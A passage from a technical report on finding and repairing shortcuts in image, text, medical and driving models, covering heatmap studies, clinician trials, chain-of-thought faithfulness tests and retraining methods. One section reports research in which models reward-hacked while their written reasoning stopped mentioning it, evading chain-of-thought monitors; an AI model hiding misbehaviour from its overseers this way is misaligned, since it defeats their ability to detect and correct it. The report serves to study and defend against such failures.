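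In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind on a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical marker ink on the skin. They also cropped the ink out of the images. Specificity is the share of benign moles that the model classifies as benign, and sensitivity is the share of melanomas that it classifies as melanoma.

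| Images of the same 130 lesions | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 84.1% | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 45.8% | 100% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to exclude the ink | 97.2% | 100% | 0.993 |

The ink raised false alarms among the benign moles from 17 to 58. Simple gradient heatmaps also highlighted the ink, so in this case the explanation and the intervention agreed. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images.

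The ink increased the model's melanoma scores, but the AUC fell only slightly because it depends only on the ranking, and most melanomas still ranked above most benign moles. The harm came when the ink pushed benign moles' scores over the fixed threshold for "melanoma". An intervention test should measure the decisions the system will make, as well as any summary score.

The cropped images show that an edit can change more than intended. If cropping had removed only the effect of the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%. It rose to 97.2%, so cutting away the surrounding skin or enlarging the mole within the frame probably also helped. The usual safeguard is a control edit that makes a similar change somewhere irrelevant, like the 1,000 random patch swaps in the COVID-19 study described earlier.

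Adding a feature and removing it can also give different results. In that COVID-19 study, swapping the marker affected the negative X-ray much more than the positive one. A developer who had edited only positive X-rays might have wrongly dismissed the marker.

### Screening and verifying patterns in text

Editing photographs one at a time is slow, and somebody has to suspect the feature first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates much of the process for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if it has a statistically significant link with one of the labels and the link also appears in a separate part of the data.

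Their main dataset was MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high in pairs with the word "never" as in pairs without it. A model trained on this data may or may not use the word, and UNMASK checks in two stages whether it does.

The first stage is a screen that needs no edited text. It uses the examples that contradict the pattern, here pairs that contain "never" but aren't contradictions, and calculates how often the model still answers "contradiction":

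r = P(model answers y | pattern present, right answer is not y).

If r is significantly higher than the rate for examples without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the second stage. The same screen would work on the 1,000 scans, because the tint-based model predicts cancer for all ten healthy scans from hospital B and for none of the 490 healthy scans from hospital A.

A difference in these rates can still have another cause. Healthy patients at hospital B might, for example, have other conditions that look like cancer. The second stage therefore edits the examples. One language model, GPT-4o, rewrites a text with as few changes as possible so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. The line of code checks that the pattern has gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on what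 went wrong. For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

where p(y | text) is the probability that the classifier gives to the suspected label. UNMASK confirms a shortcut if the average Δp is negative, statistically significant and larger than a minimum size (3 percentage points in the MNLI tests).

Ten patterns in MNLI passed the statistical test. The second stage confirmed nine of them for the language model BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a model of the same size with more thorough pre-training. Both classifiers learned from the same data, so examining the data alone could not have revealed this difference. The pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second) had no confirmed effect on either model, so even a strong spurious correlation in the data is not reliable evidence that a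 particular model uses it.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a task where they expected no shortcuts. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. The second stage tested five such words or patterns in one dataset and eight in another, and confirmed none as shortcuts. This is encouraging, but the editing method makes the result likely, because GPT-4o has to remove a word while keeping the review negative. It therefore expresses the same opinion in other words, which the classifier can use instead.

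In an audit of 100 accepted edits, only 94 had kept the right answer. When a text contains several suspected patterns, UNMASK usually removes them all together, so Δp is an upper limit on the effect of each one. On a dataset of toxic comments, the researchers confirmed all ten suspected patterns for BERT when they removed patterns together, but one failed the test when they removed it alone. UNMASK also can't find patterns that a line of code can't express, such as a writer's style or the topic of a text.

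### Explanations of models with known shortcuts

Researchers need models with known shortcuts to learn how often explanations miss them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such models for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those of children who had not reached puberty had the tag.

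To check what each model had learned, they then added the confounder to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the chosen class. They called a model reliant if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did. In the melanoma study, the classifier called 91 lesions benign without ink but only 49 with it, so the ink made at least 46% of those 91 switch. Models with inserted confounders may therefore have stronger shortcuts than real products do, which should make the shortcuts easier to find.

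The next table gives results for heatmaps of the hand X-rays with the tag. The figures measure how similar two images are, with 1 meaning identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive signals.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
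|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: reliant model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present: normal model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: reliant model's map and normal model's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present and the model relied on it. But the values in the second row are not much lower than those in the first, so the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. A developer who saw such a map could easily conclude that a sound model was using a shortcut.

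The last row represents a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks at images without one. With Guided Backpropagation, the two models' maps were so similar that the developer would have no warning. The other methods produced maps that differed more, but this would rarely help, because the developer has no normal model for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the images contained it.

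Concept vectors detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers tested for those concepts by name. The scores for ordinary clinical concepts did not differ detectably between models that relied on a confounder and normal models. Concept vectors gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, though. Influence functions responded to all three confounders, including the blur. When a test image contained the confounder, more of the most influential training images did too. A person still has to choose the right test image and notice what the training images have in common.

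The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who had not been warned about confounders gave the reliant model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. Among participants who knew which confounders to look for, only those with concept-based explanations rejected it, with a median of 2. Participants who saw influential training images gave both reliant and normal models a median of 3.

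### Why the verdicts differ

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and added a confounder (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction) to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. They scored each heatmap by how much of the confounder was covered by the 10% of pixels with the highest relevance.

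SHAP, a perturbation method that uses Shapley values, did best among the methods that work on an existing model. It was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that calculates its answer from its own heatmaps, performed best overall, but a developer would have to replace the original model with it. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the confounder, which is consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study.

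Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of images. Sun and colleagues scored only X-rays whose classification changed when they added or removed the confounder, so there was always an effect for a faithful heatmap to show. Adebayo and colleagues also used images without the confounder, where even a perfect heatmap could not have highlighted it. Sun and colleagues also judged the heatmaps with a program that was given the confounder's location, whereas the uninformed participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had to notice a feature and realise that it was a problem.

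The studies also covered different methods and confounders. All four heatmap methods in the 2022 study use gradients, and Sun and colleagues found that gradient methods did poorly too. Unlike the blur, the confounders in the chest X-rays were all plainly visible objects or marks. So a developer who suspects a visible confounder has good reason to try SHAP on images that contain it. The chest X-ray results provide little evidence about whether anyone would find a confounder they did not suspect.

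Heatmaps may contain clues that people overlook. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Montero and colleagues argue that the similarity figures in the 2022 study are hard to interpret and can't be compared between kinds of explanation. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each confounder, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models on simple images of shapes, then trained the second classifier to identify which kind of model an explanation came from. They tested it on explanations from unseen models, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

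Heatmaps and influential examples did best. They often revealed reliance on the confounder even when the image lacked it, as long as the image belonged to the class that usually had the confounder. Perhaps the model was still responding to the place where the confounder usually appeared. Accuracy fell sharply when the confounder was noise across the whole image. This approach needs many models with a known confounder, so it measures how much information explanations contain but doesn't give developers a way to search for unknown shortcuts.

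Explanations do even worse when the shortcut is to ignore part of the task. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of models that answer questions about pictures, such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" They trained two models with the same architecture. The first learned from pictures in which every red square was to the left of the blue circle, so it could count the red squares and ignore the circle. The second learned from pictures that also had red squares elsewhere, so it had to use their positions.

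Changing the pictures made the models easy to tell apart. The shortcut model was 100% accurate on its own kind of picture but 49% accurate on pictures with extra squares. Its accuracy fell to 8% on questions with two reference objects but stayed at 100% on questions that didn't involve position.

The explanations did not distinguish the shortcut model from the sound one. The researchers measured how much of each heatmap's relevance fell on the objects needed for a correct solution. With MultiViz, the figure was about 0.44 for both models. With MultiSHAP, it was 0.689 for the shortcut model and 0.616 for the sound one, so the worse model looked slightly better. Some overlap is inevitable because both models have to find the red squares, but a faithful explanation should still have shown that the shortcut model made little use of the blue circle or the word "left".

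These pictures are small artificial grids, and the methods might do better on photographs. But a real system can also skip a step, such as checking which organ a tumour is in, and a heatmap would then have no ruler or tag to highlight.

### Whether clinicians notice a misleading model

Developers sometimes hope that users will catch the remaining shortcuts from the explanation beside each output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. They diagnosed two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three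 with a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps as explanations of the models' outputs.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy from the baseline of 73.0% |
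|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a 7.2-point reduction would have offset less than two-thirds of the loss.

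This seems to conflict with the experiment on wolves and huskies, where almost all the students noticed the snow after seeing explanations. But the students had to work out how a classifier behaved and had ten examples to compare, while the clinicians had to diagnose patients and saw only three cases with a biased model. The clinicians therefore had less reason and less opportunity to look for a pattern. Heatmaps may help a reviewer who audits a model even if they are of little help to a busy doctor.

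Wrong advice is hard to resist even without a heatmap. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

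Later results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or named concepts were associated with better decisions. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile.

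Some of the positive results don't isolate the effect of the explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the accuracy of three radiologists rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heatmaps. They always read the scans without heatmaps first, so part of the gain may have come from seeing each scan twice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) used proper comparison groups, with 4,302 participants, and found that explanations helped people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. But the participants were members of the public reading text, and the experiment didn't test whether they could spot a biased model.

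The most relevant evidence for safety is how well people perform when the model is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, but also notes that reassuring explanations and time pressure sometimes led clinicians to rely too much on a system. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, explanations slightly reduced clinicians' confidence when the model was wrong, but the result was too uncertain to confirm the effect.

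A useful trial records the clinician's first decision, the model's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends, and counts how many correct decisions became incorrect. It can also include false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the explanations without telling the doctors. If doctors are just as willing to follow a recommendation with a nonsensical explanation, the explanation is not working as a check.

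### A protocol for confirming or dismissing a shortcut

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about how a model works should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict new behaviour. The following steps apply those standards to a suspected shortcut.

1. Before testing, write down the suspected feature, the answer it should favour and the smallest effect that would matter in use.
2. On existing data, find examples where the feature is present but the right answer is different. Compare the model's error rate there with its error rate on similar examples without the feature.
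3. Add the feature to examples that lack it and remove it from examples that have it. Make control edits of the same size elsewhere, and ask a specialist to confirm that the right answer has not changed.
4. Train a copy of the model on data with an inserted confounder, and check that the same test detects it.
5. Repeat the test on new examples, and check whether the model fails in the groups where the shortcut predicts it should.

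| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Adding the feature moves outputs towards the suspected answer by more than the smallest important effect, control edits do much less, and the result holds on new examples | Confirmed, even if removing the feature changes little |
| Neither adding nor removing the feature has an important effect, the confidence intervals exclude one, and the test detects the inserted confounder | Dismissed for this feature, model and operational domain |
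| The screen finds extra errors but the edits have no effect | Look for another feature that accompanies the suspected one |
| Control edits have as much effect as the real ones | Find a cleaner way to edit the examples |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and an important effect | Undecided, so test more examples |

Ruling out a shortcut usually takes more examples than confirming one. If a developer edits 300 randomly chosen images and no answer changes, the true rate of change could still be about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for rare rulers. In a screening programme with 100,000 patients, a 1% rate could mean up to 1,000 changed answers if every patient's image contained the suspected feature. The developer therefore has to choose the highest acceptable rate with the intended use in mind.

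## When the explanation is the model's own written reasoning

Language models, and the medical and driving models built on them, can write out reasons before or with their answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is easier to read than a heatmap and can describe things a heatmap can't show, such as a step in a diagnosis. But a chain of thought is itself an output of the model, whereas a heatmap is computed by a program from the model's internal calculations or from its responses to edited inputs. Training rewards text that resembles the examples or leads to a well-scored answer, and text can do either without mentioning everything that affected the answer.

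Suppose a vision-language model receives a scan from hospital B and writes, "The nuclei are enlarged and irregular, so this is cancer." The scan's purple tint might have determined the answer directly, and the sentence about nuclei had no effect. Or the tint might have led the model to write that sentence, which then led to the answer. A pathologist reading the explanation would see no sign of the tint in either case, so a developer has to test both whether the answer depends on the text and whether the text omits something that influenced the answer.

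### Planting a cue

The usual test for omissions plants a cue, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B", where B is wrong. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of cue. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each cue. A cue counted as influential if the answer changed to the planted one. The faithfulness rate is then

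(influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all influenced answers).

Cues influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model's written reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size. It also depended on the cue and on how the reasoning was judged. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a keyword search that passed unclear cases to three other language models.

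| Planted cue | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate with keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any matching phrase, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then presents an apparently independent argument for B could pass the keyword search but fail Claude Sonnet 4's check. Differences like this make rates from separate studies hard to compare. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's cues were more explicit, and the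 model may have changed between the studies.

Many models produce a long reasoning trace and then a short answer for the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A hospital that stores only the final answers would lose most of the evidence.

Some researchers think the test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can carry a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. In one of its examples, the reasoning a model wrote after seeing a cue skipped options such as glaciers and grasslands and went on to the answer the cue suggested. Researchers can divide a cue's effect into an indirect part, which passes through the text, and a direct part, which does not. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model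 many times from different points in its reasoning to find which sentences shift the answers. These methods can help a researcher who has the reasoning both with and without the cue, but a doctor who reads a single chain of thought has no way to notice which options are missing from it.

### Clinical questions and medical images

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and planted a cue in each, plainly stating that a particular option was correct.

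| Model | Accuracy without a cue | Chose the planted wrong answer | Explanations that mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | Almost none |

The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle ones. Claude's explanations mentioned the cue most often, but Claude still followed it more often than ChatGPT did.

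They also had each model quote the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then deleted one quoted part at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This suggests that many of the stated steps were unnecessary, but it doesn't prove that the models ignored them. If either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, deleting one won't change the answer, just as covering one of two confounders can leave a score unchanged.

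In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) examined whether models that mention a cue are more likely to resist it. They asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL about the colours of polygons in 50 pictures that it had described correctly without cues. They then added marks to each picture to endorse a wrong answer, and later added a written suggestion of the same answer.

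| | Marks only | Marks and written suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Chose it without mentioning any cue | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The model made more errors but mentioned the cue more often, so counting only silent errors would make it look much better. Three of the four models tested showed this pattern on the polygons. In 35 of Qwen2.5-VL's 49 errors, the explanation mentioned the written suggestion but left out the marks. Asking for visual evidence and an acknowledgment of any cues reduced silent errors from six to none on 40 matched pictures, but total errors stayed at 39.

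One can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance* with two medical models and questions about X-rays and other scans. A separate language model changed one clinical detail in the medical model's reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, and worked out which answer the edited text implied. The researchers then inserted the edited text as though the medical model had just written it, and let the model continue from there to its answer.

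LLaVA-Med changed its answer to the one implied by the edited text in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6%. When the researchers instead put the edited text in the question, labelled as evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. Rewording the evidence without changing a clinical detail altered fewer than 3% of answers, so most of the changes came from the content of the edit. But LLaVA-Med's apparent faithfulness also depended heavily on how the edit was inserted. Both models were least likely to follow edits that swapped left and right, which is worrying because confusing the sides can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one.

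These results show that the text often affects the answer, but not that it is a complete account of how the model reached it. A model could respond to the tint by writing about irregular nuclei and then base its answer on that sentence. Editing the sentence would change the answer without revealing the tint's influence.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Vision-language-action models for driving take in camera images and usually the car's recent motion, then produce text and a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. A model might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian and then plan a slower path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a prominent example, writes its reasoning before it generates the trajectory. The architecture allows the trajectory to depend on this reasoning but doesn't require it, because the trajectory can also depend directly on the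 images and motion.

Training such a model requires recorded drives with written reasons. Earlier datasets often contained vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, or events that had not yet happened at the moment of the decision. NVIDIA's team tried to avoid these problems with a fixed procedure:

1. Select 20-second clips in which the car makes a clear decision, such as stopping for a traffic light.
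2. Choose a keyframe, usually about half a second before the car starts to change its behaviour.
3. From the two seconds before the keyframe, list the things that could have affected the decision, such as a pedestrian or a lane closure.
4. From the six seconds after it, identify what the car did, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering, chosen from a fixed list.
5. Write a short reason that links the decision to causes from step 3.

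People label or check about 10% of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest. GPT-5 also graded a sample of the labels by answering true-or-false questions, and it agreed with human graders 92% of the time. It scored these labels 132.8% higher than free-form reasoning for valid cause and effect. GPT-5 could miss mistakes in labels it wrote itself, although its agreement with human graders reduces that concern.

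A label explains the recorded car's behaviour, so even a perfect label doesn't explain the behaviour of a model trained on it. Whoever writes the label also sees what the car did next. The dataset in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) pairs camera frames with plots of the car's path and speed, but the written justification isn't allowed to mention the plots, so it reads like a reason formed before the manoeuvre. A model could learn to write such reasons and, separately, to imitate the paths, and it would score well on both even if its reasons had no connection to its driving.

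Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that connection in four models: Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They kept the scene fixed and edited the model's reasoning. One edit replaced "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the path was clear. Others reversed a direction, borrowed a decision from another scene, or deleted the text. Because any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they also made a paraphrase with the same meaning and calculated

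Δ = (shift in the path after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase).

If an edit moved the path by 50 centimetres and the paraphrase moved it by 40, only 10 centimetres would count as an effect of meaning. In all four models, changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path little compared with blanking the cameras.

They also erased the object that the reasoning named, such as a pedestrian, from the camera images and ran the model again. If the pedestrian caused the car to slow, both the text and the path should change. If only the text changes, something else probably caused the slowing. A shadow or the glow of a tail light can reveal an erased object, so the researchers discarded scenes with such traces. From both kinds of test, they concluded that the models' reasoning is only weakly connected to their driving.

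A model that responds weakly to edits in its written reasoning may be behaving correctly. If the text wrongly states that the road is clear and the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should stop anyway. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) helps distinguish this behavior from that of a model that never uses its text. It supplied reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical whenever the model had either camera images or the car's motion history. Another model, OpenREAD, responded slightly to the text once the images were removed. Alpamayo-1.5 showed no measurable response in any of the combinations tested, so conflicting images can't fully explain why it didn't respond to the text.

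An investigator who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" in a log after a crash can't assume that the pedestrian affected the car's path, and a developer can't use such statements to rule out a shortcut. This doesn't mean that the cars drive badly.

### What happens when training targets the reasoning

Developers might try to solve the problem by penalising bad reasoning during training. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The case concerns reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well in training without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. They resemble the shortcuts in this report, except that they exploit a flaw in the scoring.

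Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while language about hacking in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

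This run was small and was not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the scoring could not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

Developers sometimes train on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an innocent error, and that later models could inherit the misleading style if their training starts from the affected models' reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on reading the reasoning, which limits the damage to the report's conclusions.

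A model's written reasoning can become uninformative even when training does not explicitly penalize mentions of hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a common training penalty, which keeps a model's text close to what the original model would have written, led models to hack while their reasoning described honest attempts at the task.

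OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the training reward could still produce more capable and better-behaved models when the training pressure was low. But once training has targeted an explanation, an explanation that shows no sign of the problem is weak evidence that the problem has gone, so the developer needs a test that training did not target.

### Penalties on heatmaps

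The same rule applies to heatmaps, though probably less strongly. One way to repair a model is to penalise it when its heatmaps assign relevance to a confounder. A model can change its written reasoning without changing what its answer depends on. But a heatmap is derived from the calculation that produces the answer, so changing the heatmap means changing that calculation, which may or may not remove the shortcut.

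The earlier toy model, score = 2 × lesion + 3 × ruler, shows how a penalty can fail. Suppose the developer penalises the gradient for the ruler, which is 3. Training could reduce it to zero by removing the ruler's effect. It could also produce

score = 2 × lesion + 9 × ruler² − 6 × ruler³.

The gradient for the ruler is now 18 × ruler × (1 − ruler), which is zero both when the ruler is absent (0) and when it is present (1). A gradient heatmap would therefore never highlight the ruler, even though adding one would raise the score by 9 − 6 = 3. Covering the ruler would reveal the effect. Integrated Gradients with a ruler-free reference image would also reveal it, because the method also measures the gradient at values between 0 and 1.

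Real training may not find this solution, but something similar can happen. In the Reveal2Revise experiments, a penalty repaired two networks but barely helped a vision transformer, even though the penalised measure fell to zero. The developer therefore can't tell from that measure whether a repair is real, but can find out by adding and removing the confounder in new images.

### Using the text to find candidates

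Written reasoning is still useful for finding features to test. If a model writes that a marker in the corner of an X-ray suggests a particular hospital, a developer has a specific suspicion that might have taken hours to form from heatmaps. The text can also reveal that the model skipped a step, such as checking the position of red squares before counting them. *CoT Monitoring* found that reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini could catch far more reward hacks than examining its actions and outputs alone, even when the reader was the weaker GPT-4o.

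A developer can collect the full reasoning traces for a model's errors, have a language model list every feature they mention that should not affect the answer, and then edit each feature in the inputs to see whether the answer changes. This test is necessary because a trace may mention a feature that had no effect. Looking for more features after finding the first is also worthwhile, since an explanation that mentions one feature can omit another, as most of the explanations for the polygons did.

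Reasoning that doesn't mention a cue is much harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL made 49 errors when both cues were present, and its text mentioned the marks in the picture in only eight of them. At that rate, a reader would need to read 17 affected answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the marks mentioned at least once, and would not know beforehand which answers were affected. If the model never mentions a particular confounder, reading more answers will not reveal it.

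## Repairing the model and judging the repair

After a test confirms a shortcut, the developer has to change the model and then show that the change worked. Most repairs start from the trained model, because retraining on the same data would probably produce the same shortcut. They differ mainly in whether they require more data, a group label for every example, a mask, or an expert's time.

### Giving the small groups more weight

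The most direct repair is to collect more examples for the small groups, or discard some from the large ones, and retrain. This needs no access to the model's internals and no assumption about how the network represents the confounder. A developer who can't get more data can instead give the rare examples more weight. In the 1,000 scans, each of the ten healthy scans from hospital B would count 49 times as much as a healthy scan from hospital A. But a large network can memorise ten scans whatever their weight, and can then fit the training data without learning about the cells.

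Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced, retrains only the network's last layer, using a set with equally many examples from every group. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. DFR assumes that the earlier layers have learned to recognise both the cells and the tint, and that the shortcut arises because the last layer gives the tint too much weight. Retraining this layer is fast and adds almost no hyperparameters to tune. The balanced set should contain examples that the model hasn't trained on, because a model that has memorised them makes almost no errors for DFR to correct. Since every group must contribute equally many examples, the smallest group limits the set's size.

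Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the goal of training. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

A model that uses only the tint misclassifies 2% of the 1,000 scans overall but every scan in its worst group. A model that uses the cells and misclassifies 10% of each group has a 10% error rate both overall and in its worst group. Ordinary training favours the first model because it minimises average error, while group DRO favours the second because it minimises error in the worst group.

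The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues trains on all the groups at once and raises the weight of those with high losses. It can also add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting. This adds 0.35C for a group of 8 and 0.05C for a group of 392, which raises the small groups' weight further. Memorisation is a problem here too because it drives every group's loss to zero, so the method needs strong regularisation or early stopping. It also needs a group label for every training and validation example.

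### Penalising or removing the confounder

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017 to penalise a model for using the wrong part of the input. The developer marks the irrelevant region of each image, and training minimises

ordinary loss + λ × Σᵢ (mᵢ × gᵢ)²,

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, mᵢ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This suits a ruler or a hospital tag. It doesn't suit a purple tint, because a mask that covers the tint also covers the cells.

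Other repairs use a concept vector, so the confounder doesn't need a place of its own in the image. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) replaces the confounder's part of each activation with a fixed value. If v is a concept vector of length 1, a is an image's activation, and z is the average activation of images without the confounder, the new activation is

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v.

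Suppose a layer has two neurons, with v = (0, 1) and z = (1, 0.2), and an image's activation is a = (0.7, 3). Then v · a is 3 and v · z is 0.2, so the new activation is (0.7, 3) − (0, 3) + (0, 0.2) = (0.7, 0.2). The first neuron keeps its value, but the second is now 0.2 for every image, so later layers can't use it to tell images apart.

This works only if the vector is accurate. Suppose the confounder affects only the second neuron, but a few unrepresentative examples lead the developer to estimate v as (0.6, 0.8). The same calculation then gives about (−0.54, 1.35). This distorts the first neuron's value, which may carry information about the disease, and leaves much of the confounder in place. P-ClArC also removes the concept for every class. In a model that recognises many kinds of object, a timestamp may be a confounder for fish but a useful clue for digital clocks.

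Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and trains the later layers to ignore the confounder. It minimises

ordinary loss + λ × (∇f(a) · v)²,

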